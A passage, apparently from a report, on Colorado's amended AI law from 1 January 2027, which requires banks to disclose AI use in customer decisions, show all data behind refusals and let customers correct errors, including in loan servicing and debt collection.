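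Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A list of the largest contributions would not be enough, because banks must also show data that hardly affected the result. A complete record would include that data and make corrections easier to act on. If an applicant shows that a debt belongs to someone else, the bank can correct the input, rerun the reader and see whether the refusal still stands.
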